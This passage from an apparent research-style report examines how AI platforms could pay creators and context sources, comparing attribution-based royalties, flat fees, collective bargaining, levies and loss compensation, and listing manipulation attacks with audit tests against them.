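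Fixing the authors' total share in advance would remove most of the developer's motive to manipulate scores through further training, because high scores for free works would no longer reduce the authors' total payment. Further training could still move money from one author to another, but the developer would gain from this only if it owned some of the paid works or had a cheaper deal with some of the authors.

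### Choosing the pages and keeping the records

A platform that pays context sources can pay less without changing its model, because it decides which pages the model reads. In the separable article, pages A and B explain the same fact. If the platform owns A, it can leave out B and save the 25 cents B would have earned, and the article will be just as good. An auditor who recalculated the payments from the pages in the context would find no mistake.

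The platform also chooses the judge model, the similarity threshold and the number of test runs. If repeated runs give different results, it can keep the one with the lowest payout. A third party can check MaxShapley fairly easily, because running it doesn't require access to the platform's model.

The third party still needs honest records, including some that the calculation doesn't use. To check whether the platform is omitting pages, an auditor needs the list of pages the search considered as well as those the model read. It also needs the complete prompt and the revenue figures. Burnat and Davidson mention separate evidence that limited access to platforms' data can leave auditors with blind spots even where the law requires transparency.

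A platform that pays out a fixed sum has little reason to look for cheating by contributors, because those who use false names or submit copies take money from other contributors and cost the platform nothing. The other contributors, or an auditor working for them, have a stronger reason to run the tests.

### A checklist of tests

Each test should compare a cheat's total earnings, minus the cost of cheating, with what the same person would earn honestly. It should also measure how much money honest contributors lose because of the defence, since a badly chosen similarity threshold can reduce their pay. The platform should repeat the tests whenever it changes its judge, thresholds or model.

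Identity checks, provenance records and outside auditors stop different attacks. An identity check links every account to a verified person or company, so it catches people who split their work among several names. It doesn't stop someone from using a friend's name, and it is a burden for writers who need to stay anonymous. Provenance records show where a work came from and when it first appeared, which helps identify copies, restatements and altered data. Outside auditors can check the platform's records and its choice of pages.

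| Attack | Test before launch | What helps | What does not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies under several names | Submit copies and paraphrases of one page under new names | Grouping near-copies, provenance records | A loose similarity threshold |
| Clean split among several names | Cut an indispensable page in two and use two names | Identity checks, a charge per name for each item | Comparing the content |
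| Page that restates the platform's answers | Publish a page based on an earlier answer and ask the question again | Provenance records with reliable dates | Scoring how well pages support the answer |
| Training data altered to score highly | Score the same works before and after small changes | Comparing submissions with the published originals | Identity checks |
| Data swapped during joint training | Compare file fingerprints across retrainings | Truth-Shapley, or an auditor who holds a sealed copy | Identity checks |
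| Padded prompts | Add random identifiers to a request | A judge that decides which details matter | Scoring by surprisal |
| Fake views and plays | Buy fake plays of a test item | Dividing each subscriber's own fee, delaying payment until checks are complete | Counting buyers or spending |
| Further training and unlearning by the developer | Score the same outputs with the model before and after | A share for authors fixed in advance | An auditor who only recalculates the scores |
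| Leaving out pages that cost money | Rerun a sample of searches and look for equally good pages that the platform dropped | An outside auditor with the full list of search results | Records of only the pages the model read |
| Missing or altered records | Have contributors compare their own records with the platform's | Signed, timestamped logs that an auditor also holds | Logs that only the platform keeps |

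## Choosing between a flat fee and a royalty

Even if nobody games the scores, they contain errors, and the form of the contract determines who bears the cost of those errors. Suppose a developer wants to train a music model on a guitarist's catalogue. It could pay her a flat fee of $1,000 a month or a royalty that varies with her measured contribution. The royalty also averages $1,000 a month, but it is $500 in half the months and $1,500 in the other half, mainly because the scores are inaccurate.

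If she has rent to pay, she will prefer the fee. Economists often model this preference by subtracting a penalty for risk from the average payment:

value to the creator = average payment − (risk aversion ÷ 2) × variance of the payment

With money measured in thousands of dollars and a risk aversion of 2, the risk penalty is 0.25, or $250. The royalty would therefore have to average $1,250 to match the fee's value to the musician. The flat fee removes this risk, but it pays her the same whether the model draws on her playing in thousands of songs or in none.

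### Paying only on informative signals

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström analysed contracts in which the payer sees the result of someone's work but not the effort behind it. The result depends partly on luck, so the payer may want a second measure. Holmström proved that basing pay partly on a second measure improves the contract whenever that measure adds any information about what the person did, even if it is imperfect. Otherwise, pay should not depend on it.

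Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives burglary insurance as an example. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much a burglar takes. The policyholder should then pay a fixed amount towards any loss, to give them a reason to fit the locks, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large. Once a break-in has happened, the size of the loss gives no further information about whether the policyholder fitted good locks.

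A guitarist's score can likewise rise for reasons unrelated to her work, such as a film that makes guitar music fashionable. The scores of other guitar catalogues would rise too, so the platform could subtract their average rise from her score and base her pay on the result.

The lecture also explains why many contracts combine a fixed sum with a constant rate. A bonus for passing a monthly target tempts a salesperson who has already passed it to save the next sale for the following month, but a constant rate rewards every sale equally. In the simplest model, the best rate is:

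rate = 1 ÷ (1 + risk aversion × variance of the noise × how quickly extra effort becomes harder)

If the product in the brackets is 1, the rate is 50%. If the noise variance is 20 times as large, the rate falls to about 5%.

### A benchmark for the royalty rate

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, apply this reasoning to music catalogues used as training data. Each creator, who may be an artist or a label, licenses a whole catalogue and receives:

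payment = fixed fee + royalty rate × attribution score × revenue

The benchmark royalty rate is the informativeness of the scores divided by risk aversion, up to a maximum of 100%. Informativeness is the covariance of measured and true contributions divided by the variance of measured contributions. If it is 0.05 and a score is 10 points above its average, the best guess is that the true contribution is half a point above its average. With ordinary measurement noise, informativeness equals s ÷ (1 + s), where s is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the noise.

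| Signal-to-noise ratio | Informativeness | Royalty rate, risk aversion 1 | Royalty rate, risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 80% | 40% |
| No noise | 1 | 100% | 50% |

A platform that wanted only profit would pay a pure flat fee instead of using these rates, even if attribution were perfect. The creator accepts any contract worth as much to her as staying out, so the platform has to compensate her for any risk a royalty adds. It gets nothing in return for that extra compensation, because in this model she has already made the music.

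Zhang and colleagues prove this themselves and then add another aim, which is that payments should rise and fall with contributions. A platform might value this for its own sake, or an auditor or regulator might require it. The benchmark rate is the one that maximises:

rate × covariance of score-based pay and true value − (risk aversion ÷ 2) × rate² × variance of score-based pay

The rate therefore depends on how much weight the designer gives to matching pay to contribution. The formula sets that weight to one, with no stated reason.

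The royalty this formula gives also depends on the unit of money. The guitarist's risk aversion is 2 if she counts in thousands of dollars but 0.002 if she counts in dollars, although her preferences are the same. Dividing an informativeness of 0.048 by 0.002 instead of 2 would raise her royalty from 2.4% to the maximum of 100%. Holmström's formula avoids this because a change of unit cancels out. The rates in the table are useful for comparing creators with the same risk aversion, but a platform should not copy them into a contract.

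The framework also assumes that scores average zero, so a royalty adds money in good months and takes it away in bad ones, and the fixed fee provides all of the creator's average income. A platform that could not collect money from musicians in bad months would need a different formula.

### Measuring informativeness in two music models

Zhang and colleagues ran two experiments to test how informative current scores are. For audio, they fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, a model that generates recordings, on 475 tracks by 22 artists, and generated 200 clips with it. They also fine-tuned 22 more models, each without one artist's catalogue. They defined an artist's true contribution to a clip as the increase in the loss on that clip when the artist's catalogue was left out of training. They compared this with scores from EK-FAC and from D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models.

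The other experiment used a model that writes melodies and chords as symbols. It covered 100 artists and tested LoGra and TRAK on 500 generated pieces per model. The table shows the audio results.

| Audio experiment, 22 artists | EK-FAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Typical size of the score per unit of true contribution | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores fell as their contribution rose | 6 | 3 |
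| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of the welfare gap closed | 10.6% | 9.8% |

The two methods ranked the artists about equally badly, but their scores differed by a factor of about 1,500. In the symbolic experiment, the factor was about ten trillion. A factor that was the same for every artist would not have changed how a fixed pool was divided, but this one varied from artist to artist and was sometimes negative, so some artists would have earned less for contributing more. The platform can estimate each artist's factor only by retraining without that artist's catalogue.

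Only one artist had a signal-to-noise ratio above 1, roughly the level at which the researchers consider a royalty better than a fee. This was a classical musician with 31 tracks, and D-TRAK and EK-FAC gave that catalogue scores of opposite signs. At a risk aversion of 2, the benchmark payment was close to a flat fee for everyone. No artist in the symbolic experiment reached that signal-to-noise threshold.

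The welfare gap is how much more the benchmark is worth with perfect scores than with useless ones. Closing half of it would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high, which would raise the median artist's ratio from about 0.05 to about 1. The gap counts the match between pay and contribution as a benefit, so it is not money that anyone would earn.

### How far to trust the measurements

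The measured true contributions were probably noisy themselves, because Zhang and colleagues trained only one model without each catalogue. By comparison, *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a more efficient attribution method, used 2,550 training runs to check the effect of removing 50 texts one at a time, averaging over 50 random starting points.

Noise of this kind makes a good attribution method look worse than it is. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that retraining caused 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of training data for an image classifier, but only 0.19 and 0.39 times as much for two language models. If the music experiment was as noisy as the image classifier, the median signal-to-noise ratio would be about 0.27 instead of 0.05, and the benchmark royalty would rise from 2.4% to about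 10.5%, still well below 25%. This comparison is rough because the music experiment looked at differences between clips, not between training sets.

Another flaw could have the opposite effect. The researchers report that the loss rose in 97.6% of cases when they left a catalogue out, and take this as a sign that their measure works. But the full model had generated the clips, so almost any other model would probably have a higher loss on them, even one retrained on all 22 catalogues. They would need to train such a model to find out how much of the increase came from the missing music. Listeners might also hear an artist's style in a clip whose loss barely changed.

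A test of a different kind of method supports the same conclusion. In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned 648 music models on chosen clips, such as three or six recordings by one musician. They then checked whether software that compares sounds could match each generated piece to the right clips. Its accuracy varied widely with the type of prompt and the feature it had to identify, and they judged it unreliable. This task should have been easier than tracing a song to one of millions of recordings, because each model was fine-tuned on so few clips.

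### The same contract for everyone

A platform that offers every creator the same contract will lose some of them. Suppose the contract is worth $1,000 a month to each of three musicians, who could earn $300, $700 and $1,600 without it. Only the musician who could earn $1,600 will refuse. Zhang and colleagues show that creators with the best alternatives leave first. They also argue that these are usually the most distinctive creators, whose music a model can't easily reproduce from other people's, but this is an assumption.

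In August 2020, the stock-photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) found that photographers with pictures in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% fewer pictures a month. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly. The photographers did not cut back on Instagram, so they were avoiding Unsplash rather than giving up photography. However, Unsplash offered its pictures free of charge, so the study does not show how photographers would respond to a uniform payment.

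Zhang and colleagues also claim that when creators complement each other, losing several reduces value by more than the sum of the separate losses, but the inequality should be reversed. Suppose a model needs both a reggae producer and a classical composer to make a fusion track worth $100. Losing either one costs $100, and losing both also costs $100, which is less than the $200 sum of the separate losses. The combined loss exceeds the sum when creators can replace each other, as with the two pages that gave the same fact about damp walls. A platform should therefore worry about losing one irreplaceable creator, and about losing the last of a group of similar ones.

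The platform could do all of this without a royalty by paying each creator a different flat fee. But it would have to find out what each could earn elsewhere, and creators would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Competing on attribution quality

In the framework, better attribution helps a platform attract creators only if its scores are the best. Suppose a guitarist can license her catalogue to just one platform. The leading platform's informativeness for her catalogue is 0.3 and its rival's is 0.1 (invented figures), so she signs with the leader. If the rival improves to 0.25, she still signs with the leader but can demand better terms. The rival has spent money on attribution and gains nothing until it passes 0.3.

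Zhang and colleagues conclude that lagging platforms invest too little in attribution, but their formulas do not support this. Until the lagging platform overtakes the leader, the guitarist gains exactly what the leader loses, so the total payoff stays the same. Once it overtakes, its profit equals the increase in the total payoff. The lagging platform therefore has the right incentive to invest.

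The result also requires exclusive licences and depends on the assumption that matching pay to contribution creates value, which platforms can use to outbid each other. If platforms wanted only profit, they would all offer flat fees, and better attribution would not help any of them win creators.

### Creators who smooth their scores

If creators report their own scores, a royalty gives them a reason to make the scores look steadier than they are. The guitarist whose royalty alternates between $500 and $1,500 could report steadier scores and receive $750 and $1,250 instead. Her average income would stay at $1,000, but her risk penalty would fall from $250 to $62.50, leaving her better off by the equivalent of $187.50 a month. Zhang and colleagues prove that creators gain from such smoothing under any contract with a constant royalty rate above zero. Adding random noise to the scores never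 benefits creators, and raising the average benefits them unless somebody checks.

An auditor can detect smoothing by comparing the spread of the reported scores with the spread at the start of the contract. With at least 50 payment periods, the test detects a creator who shrinks the spread by 30% or more at least 95% of the time, but 50 monthly payments take more than four years. It would be simpler not to let creators report scores, since they normally can't compute gradient-based scores themselves.

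Smoothing is not wasteful in itself, because halving the distance from the average affects her pay in the same way as halving the royalty rate and raising the fixed fee. The platform loses because it still pays her to accept a risk that she has removed. It could offer the smoothing openly by paying on a rolling average and lowering the fee.

### Longer periods and samples

Averaging over a longer period reduces the risk from random errors, but not from persistent ones. If monthly errors are independent, the error in a 12-month average has a twelfth of the variance of a single month's error. Averaging also hides real monthly changes in contribution, so it improves the signal-to-noise ratio only for lasting differences between catalogues. For a catalogue that doesn't change, those differences probably matter most.

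The length of the period matters more if creators react to single payments. In one extension of their model, Zhang and colleagues assume that a creator leaves after any month in which she is paid less than she could earn elsewhere. The fixed fee exceeds that amount only by a small premium for risk. As informativeness falls towards zero, the royalty shrinks, but the chance that she leaves in a given month rises towards 50%, because a slightly bad month is enough to cancel the premium. A pure flat fee never falls below what she could earn elsewhere, so a royalty of 2.4% could cause more departures than no royalty.

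Scoring only a sample of outputs saves computing costs but makes payments more random. Holmström points out that randomness unrelated to performance normally makes a contract worse, because the payer has to compensate for it. A platform could avoid most of this problem by using the sample to set next year's flat fee. The guitarist would know her income for the year, and her fee would still rise the next year if her catalogue had contributed more. Sampling errors would affect her fee only once a year, and averaging over many outputs would make them smaller.

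### Mixing fees and royalties

The case for a flat fee is weaker if the guitarist has not yet recorded the music. Zhang and colleagues also examine a version in which creators choose how much effort to make. The best royalty rate then depends on a number b, which compares the cost of the royalty's risk with the cost of effort:

best rate = (√(1 + 4b) − 1) ÷ 2b

In the pilot figures, b is about 0.02 and the best rate is about 98%. The best rate would be 50% if b were 2, and 20% if b were 20. The pilot figures put informativeness between 0.21 and 0.76, far above the measured levels, and nobody has measured b for working musicians. The calculation also assumes that more effort raises the average royalty, which cannot happen in the main model because its scores always average zero. The best rate could therefore be almost anything. A platform might reasonably pay a flat fee for an existing catalogue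 and a royalty on new recordings.

Unlike a flat fee, a fixed percentage of the platform's revenue grows with that revenue, and it needs no attribution scores. If the guitarist received 0.1% of revenue for her catalogue, her income would rise and fall with the platform's sales, but measurement errors would not affect it. The percentage could be based on past sales or negotiated.

*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), which reviews 78 deals, found that fixed fees for time-limited access dominate the large deals. STIM, a Swedish music rights society, pays an equal amount for training on each work. It also pays for generated songs, based on attribution where that is reliable.

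Another mixture of fee and royalty pays the royalty only for uses that the platform can record. Kim, Kim and colleagues argue in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) that estimates of training influence are not yet reliable enough for royalties. They cite evidence that the same training tracks can rank as most influential for very different outputs, a kind of error that averaging does not remove. Their system, MixAudio, generates instrument parts only from recordings supplied to it and logs which ones it used. When they replaced the recording meant to set a part's sound, the part's similarity to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, about the level for a matching pair. When they replaced the accompanying music instead, the harmony followed the new music and the sound barely changed.

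Most of the researchers work for Neutune, the company that makes the system, but these are direct tests of what each input does. A platform that logged the inputs could pay a guitarist each time a user supplied her recording, without estimating whether the model had used it. It would still need a rule for sharing the money when a part had several inputs. The log also leaves out what the model learned from her recordings in training, and a flat fee remains the safer payment for that.

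## Setting pay so that people keep making original work

A flat fee suits a catalogue that already exists, but it gives a guitarist no reason to record another album. A platform can also divide its revenue fairly and still give musicians too little reason to make new music. People's effort depends on how much more they earn by working a little harder, and under a fair split that amount may be very small.

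### Two authors and a shared payment

Suppose, as an invented example, that two authors write a guide to old houses together. An author who puts in effort e adds e to the guide's value, at a personal cost of e²/2. More effort is worthwhile until its marginal cost, e, reaches the marginal value, 1, so the efficient effort is 1 each. The guide is then worth 2, the effort costs 1 in total, and the surplus is 1.

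If the two authors split the proceeds equally, each receives half of what they add, so each stops at an effort of 0.5. The guide is worth 1, their combined effort costs 0.25, and the surplus falls to 0.75. With ten authors and equal shares, each puts in an effort of 0.1, and the surplus is 0.95 instead of 5. In Tchuente Mondjo's example of application builders, effort also equalled the share kept.

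Holmström proved in 1982 that when a payer can see only a team's joint result, no rule for dividing exactly the full proceeds among the members, equally or unequally, gives all of them the right incentive. Each member would have to receive the full value added by their own last bit of effort, but the shares of an extra dollar can add up to only a dollar.

Measuring each author's contribution encourages effort only in some cases. If the two halves of the guide sell separately, the Shapley value pays each author exactly the revenue they added, and both put in an effort of 1. But if readers won't buy one half without the other, the Shapley value splits the money equally however hard each author worked, and each author's effort falls back to 0.5.

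An outside publisher can solve the problem by breaking budget balance. It could charge each author a fee of 1 in advance and then pay each of them the full value of the guide. Each author then earns all the value their effort adds, so the guide is worth 2. The publisher collects 2 in fees and 2 in sales and pays out 4. The drawback is that the publisher gains when the guide loses value. If the value drops by 0.1, the publisher loses 0.1 in sales but pays out 0.2 less.

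### A single buyer and the originality penalty

Dai and colleagues study a developer that buys from each creator separately, at a price per unit of effort. They assume both sides can verify effort by measuring quality, for example with automated tests for code. Creators hold full rights in their work, so the developer has to pay.

In one model, the developer wants the best answer to a user's question, and each creator's work gives that answer with two kinds of error. One is specific to the creator and shrinks with effort. The other comes from a trend or prejudice that many creators share. Original creators hardly follow the trend, while imitators follow it closely. The developer combines all the work, and its revenue rises with the precision of the result.

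For an original creator, each unit of effort always adds the same value. If that value is 1 and costs are the same as in the previous example, the efficient effort is again 1. The creator works until the cost of more effort reaches the price, so a price of 0.5 brings an effort of 0.5. The developer gets 0.5 of value, pays 0.25 and keeps 0.25. At a price of 0.6, it would get 0.6 of value, pay 0.36 and keep only 0.24, because it would pay the higher price on all the effort, not just the extra. The original creator therefore does half the efficient amount of work.

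In a large market made up entirely of imitators, effort falls only to 79% of the efficient level. Their works repeat the same error, so an extra unit of effort is worth much less when effort is already high. At the efficient level, one more unit costs the developer twice what it is worth to the developer. Cutting effort by 21% raises the value of the next unit by 59% and lowers its cost by 21%, which makes the two equal. Cutting an original creator's effort doesn't raise the value of the next unit, so the developer cuts it by half.

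Dai and colleagues call this the originality penalty, meaning that original creators lose more than imitators compared with the best outcome for society, not that they are paid a lower price. The result relies on a narrow idea of originality, freedom from a common mistake about a question that has a best answer. That idea fits a builder who tests plasters while everyone else repeats the same advice, but it fits a novelist poorly. The result also depends on there being a dominant buyer, since rival developers would bid up the price.

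### Good models and imitative training data

A second version of the model extends over time, and creators use the developer's AI to help them write. The better the AI is, the more the imitators rely on it, and the more their work shares its errors. The developer can't tell who is original when it buys in bulk, so it pays everyone the same price.

Once the developer has plenty of imitative work, more of it is worth almost nothing. Suppose imitators supply nine of every ten units. The developer then pays for ten units to get one that is worth at most 1, so it loses money at any price above 0.1. In general:

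highest price = 1 ÷ (1 + imitative supply ÷ original supply)

Dai and colleagues assume that imitators respond more strongly to price than original creators do, so raising the price shifts the mix toward imitative work. If original creators can earn more elsewhere, they leave. The developer can still buy unlimited imitative work, but combining it removes only individual errors, not the shared one, so precision has a ceiling. With made-up parameter values, the ceiling is 1 if creators ignore the AI and 0.5 if they rely on it heavily. A good model can therefore worsen its own future training data even though people keep supplying new work.

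Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision", and they admit that it depends on the single price, because a developer that could pay original creators more would keep them. Their model also assumes that the developer considers only immediate profit. Developers already negotiate separately with large publishers, so the danger is greater for material they buy in bulk from people they can't identify. As evidence that AI already weakens incentives, Dai and colleagues cite studies showing that traffic to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell significantly after the release of ChatGPT. That evidence concerns a loss of readers, which would have happened whatever price a developer offered the programmers who wrote there.

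### A collective intermediary and what it has to know

Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains with the developer on behalf of all the creators. Its contract sets a price per unit of effort, equal to the value that effort adds, and a fixed sum that doesn't depend on effort. The price produces the efficient amount of work, but by itself it would leave nothing for a developer that buys only original work. The fixed sum returns some of the gain to the developer without changing anyone's effort.

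The table shows this calculation for one original creator, using the costs from the earlier examples. The calculation assumes that the two sides have equal bargaining power, that the intermediary costs nothing to run, and that nobody has other offers.

| Arrangement (invented settings) | Effort | Payment | Creator's gain after the cost of effort | Developer's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
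| Developer takes the work for free | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer sets the price | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Price equal to full value, no fixed sum | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-part contract through the intermediary | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The developer does no worse under the two-part contract than when it sets the price itself, and the creator's gain doubles. But the fixed sum in the last row is a fee of 0.25 that the creator would owe even after producing nothing. A better offer elsewhere would reduce this fee, but by the time it reached zero there would be no gain left to share. When creators' works overlap, the fixed sum can be a subsidy to them. Paying for every unit at the value of the last one then adds up to less than their combined work is worth, so some of the difference can go to the creators.

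When creators differ, the intermediary divides their joint gain by contribution. To measure each contribution, it supposes that everyone's effort rises together from zero to the efficient level and adds up what each creator contributes along the way. Original creators receive larger shares because their work stays valuable as the total grows.

All of this assumes that the intermediary knows each creator's costs, originality, effort and alternative earnings. For this reason, Dai and colleagues say their design "should not be viewed as a definitive policy solution." They concede that a developer with the same information could use a two-part contract itself, get creators to put in the efficient amount of effort and keep the entire gain, if creators were willing to pay it fees up front and trusted it to pay them later. So the efficiency comes mainly from the information and the form of the contract,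 and the intermediary's main effect is to give creators a share of the gain. Measuring originality would be hard, since the best attribution scores in the music experiments barely tracked each artist's contribution.

Ai and colleagues reach a much less favourable conclusion about middlemen when creators' costs are private. In their model, adding a data company that buys from creators and resells to a platform lowers both the platform's revenue and the total benefit to everyone. Creators can learn from the large contracts signed in advance how much the buyers value their work, so the buyers can no longer pay each creator a different price. This data company is a commercial broker, while Dai and colleagues have in mind a regulated body that breaks even. Still, creators in a real collective would also have private costs and could read its contracts.

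### Sharing AI revenue with creators who consent

A platform that hosts creators' work could ask for permission to use it in the platform's AI and offer creators a share of the AI's revenue. Gur Keinan and Omer Ben-Porat show in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* why creators may all consent and end up worse off. In their model, users divide their attention between creators and the platform's AI in proportion to quality, and the AI's quality depends on how much work creators let it use. The platform divides a fixed percentage of the AI's revenue among the creators who consent, in proportion to the quality of the work they share.

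A creator gains by consenting only if that percentage is higher than:

creator's quality ÷ (all creators' quality + AI quality built from the other creators' work)

Large creators have the most to lose from letting an AI use their work, because doing so strengthens a rival for their audience, so small creators consent first. The small creators' work improves the AI, which lowers the threshold for everyone else to consent.

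Suppose four creators have qualities of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the AI's quality is twice the total quality shared with it, and the platform returns 27% of the AI's revenue. The table shows how 100 units of revenue would be divided at each stage.

| Who has consented (invented figures) | Creator with quality 5 | Creator with quality 3 | Each creator with quality 1 | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
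| The two smallest | 35.7 | 21.4 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| All but the largest | 25.0 | 23.1 | 7.7 | 36.5 |
| Everybody | 25.7 | 15.4 | 5.1 | 48.7 |

Each of the four creators does better at the time by consenting, but they all end up with about half of what they started with. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a bad result for both. Work of a given quality also earns about half as much as before, so creators have less reason to improve it.

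The loss results partly from the model's assumption that users come only for the human work, so everything the platform keeps comes from the creators. If the AI attracted more users, creators might gain from consenting. But the example shows that creators can lose as a group even when each one chooses to participate, which gives them a reason to negotiate together.

### Paying for valuable content without detecting AI

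Some platforms let anyone post AI-generated work but can't reliably tell it from human work. Paying by volume on these platforms encourages people to upload as much AI output as they can. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes paying by the value of the content instead, whether a person or AI made it.

In the model, people who make something by hand produce what they like, at a cost. Using AI costs nothing, but the result is a random draw from whatever the AI tends to produce. Users engage more with each item when few items suit their taste. Without intervention, AI leads to too much content on some subjects and too little on others.

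Suppose a niche has four viewers per item, so each item earns 2, and the creator keeps half, or 1. A handmade item costs 1.2 to make, so nobody makes it by hand. If the platform adds a bonus of 0.3 for any item that earns at least 2, the creator receives 1.3 and the handmade item becomes worthwhile. People who use AI rarely receive the bonus because their output rarely falls in the niche. Chaimanowong finds that this kind of payment can increase valuable human work, user engagement and the platform's own profit. A 2025 model by Luo, Manzoor and Yang, which Chaimanowong cites, found instead that a platform earns most when it pays creators nothing.

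The weak point is the random draw. Anyone who notices the bonus can ask an AI for an item in the niche, and the platform would then pay for AI output there as well. That may benefit viewers, but it wouldn't keep people making original work.

### Licences, levies and compensation for losses

Lawmakers can make developers pay in several ways. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* argues for individual licences under a "learnright", an exclusive right to license a work for AI training, because AI systems take in information far faster and more cheaply than people. The market would set the price. In Dai and colleagues' analysis, original creators do half the efficient amount of work under a similar system. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) objects that licensing can't reach most of the content used in training. The largest developers sign deals with the largest rights holders,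 which leaves out individual creators and small developers.

Collective licensing would include more creators, and some collecting societies already license works to AI companies. In the United States, a collective would probably need an exemption from competition law. Dai and colleagues leave open whether creators would have to join. Setting a price is easy while people still buy the same books and songs for themselves, because the collective can use what they pay as a guide. It is much harder for work whose main buyers are AI developers.

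In November 2026, Open Future, a European policy organisation, proposed replacing bargaining with a levy. EU law lets developers train on works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Under the proposal, owners could no longer opt out for publicly available content, but they could still put their work behind a paywall and license it. Developers would pay a percentage of their EU revenue from selling access to models into a single fund. The larger part of the fund would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, and a fixed share would go to libraries, museums, public broadcasters and similar institutions. The size of the shares is still undecided. Open Future consulted the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and Mistral had already called for a levy.

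A levy supports creators' incomes but may give them little reason to do more work. At an illustrative rate of 5%, a writer whose extra work added $100 to a developer's revenue would add $5 to the fund and share that $5 with every other member. The reward for extra work therefore depends on how the collecting societies divide the money. Dividing it by book sales or library loans would reward work that readers value, and sales and loans are easier to measure than what a model learned from each work.

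Governments have moved towards compulsory payment. In June, the Dutch Council for Culture asked for a levy, according to Gore-Langton's *AI firms should pay artists for their work, culture advisers say* (2026). In November, Germany proposed charging for AI output that competes directly with human work, according to Mills's *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (2026). Rights owners who allow training would be paid through collecting societies, and those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The paper leaves "direct competition" undefined. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen European countries, led by Germany, had called for EU rules obliging AI companies to pay creators.

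Biga (2026) opposes stricter rules in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta. He argues that easier access to training data always means less money for its owners, so no rule can be best for both sides. He would keep the opt-out and rely on copyright in what the AI produces. His argument is strong for existing works, but for works not yet made, he overlooks that underpaying creators also leaves less to divide. In the table of contracts above, the creator gained and the developer lost nothing.

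The economist Joshua Gans proposes letting developers train for free and pay for the harm afterwards. Brinsa's *Involuntary Credit* (2026) describes the proposal, which Gans set out in October in an essay called "Permission to Learn". Creators couldn't refuse to have their work used for training, but those whose losses exceeded a threshold could recover their lost profits, the difference between what they would have earned if the AI had never existed and what they actually earned. If the threshold were $5,000, a novelist whose income fell from $40,000 to $25,000 because of AI would receive $15,000, while one who lost $4,000 would receive nothing.

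Paying creators afterwards for their losses has an advantage over most schemes, because nobody has to measure what a book contributed to an AI model. A novelist who expects to recover her losses also has the same reason to write as before. The essay builds on an earlier economic model in Gans (2024), *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which assumes that developers and owners can't negotiate licences at all and finds that paying afterwards can beat both full copyright and no copyright. The model also assumes that everyone can see each creator's loss once the AI is released.

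Brinsa's main objection is that proving the loss costs money. If experts cost the novelist $20,000, she won't claim $15,000, so the cost of a claim is a second, higher threshold. Gans accepts that smaller creators may struggle to collect. The novelist would also have to show that her sales fell because of AI and not because her last book was worse. Brinsa adds that training could become free before any compensation exists, since a court could make training free but only Congress could create the compensation.

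| Proposal | Can an owner refuse training? | What a creator's pay depends on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Yes | The price the owner can negotiate | Dominant buyers, no deals for small owners |
| Collective licensing | Depends on whether joining is voluntary | The collective's contract and its division rule | The collective needs information that creators may hide |
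| Open Future's levy | Only by restricting access | Size of the fund and the societies' division rule | Weak link between effort and pay |
| Gans's compensation for losses | No | Proven loss above a threshold | Cost of proving the loss |

### Publishers, labels and authors

Most of these schemes pay the rights holder, who is often not the person who made the work. Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam made this argument in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*). Authors often transfer their rights to publishers, record labels or film studios, so stronger copyright can raise those companies' income without raising the authors'.

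Izyumenko also objects to calling such payments a human right. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects people's interests in works they authored, and a publisher that buys a copyright doesn't become the author. She examined a general levy for culture and a legal right to payment for each creator, and found a weakness in each. Streaming is a precedent, where creators themselves often don't benefit when revenue grows, as Senftleben and Izyumenko (2025) note in *Author remuneration in the streaming age*.

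The gap affects effort as well as fairness. Suppose a developer pays a publisher the full value of an author's work, and the author's contract gives them a quarter of it. With the costs used above, the author's effort falls from 1 to 0.25 and the surplus from 0.5 to 0.22. An author who sold all the rights for a lump sum gains nothing from the developer's payments, except perhaps a better offer for the next book.

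Some proposals therefore pay authors separately. Open Future would reserve a share of its fund for authors and performers, who couldn't sign away their claim to it. Infojustice describes the legal scholar Geiger's proposal for compulsory payments directly to authors, and notes that comparable European schemes sometimes split the money equally with producers.

A publisher with more bargaining power than the author could still recover the money indirectly. If it expects a new author to receive $500 from the fund, it can offer an advance of $4,500 instead of $5,000. It can't do this for books already under contract, so their authors would keep the whole payment, but that money comes too late to affect how much work went into those books.

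## Judging the schemes that already pay contributors

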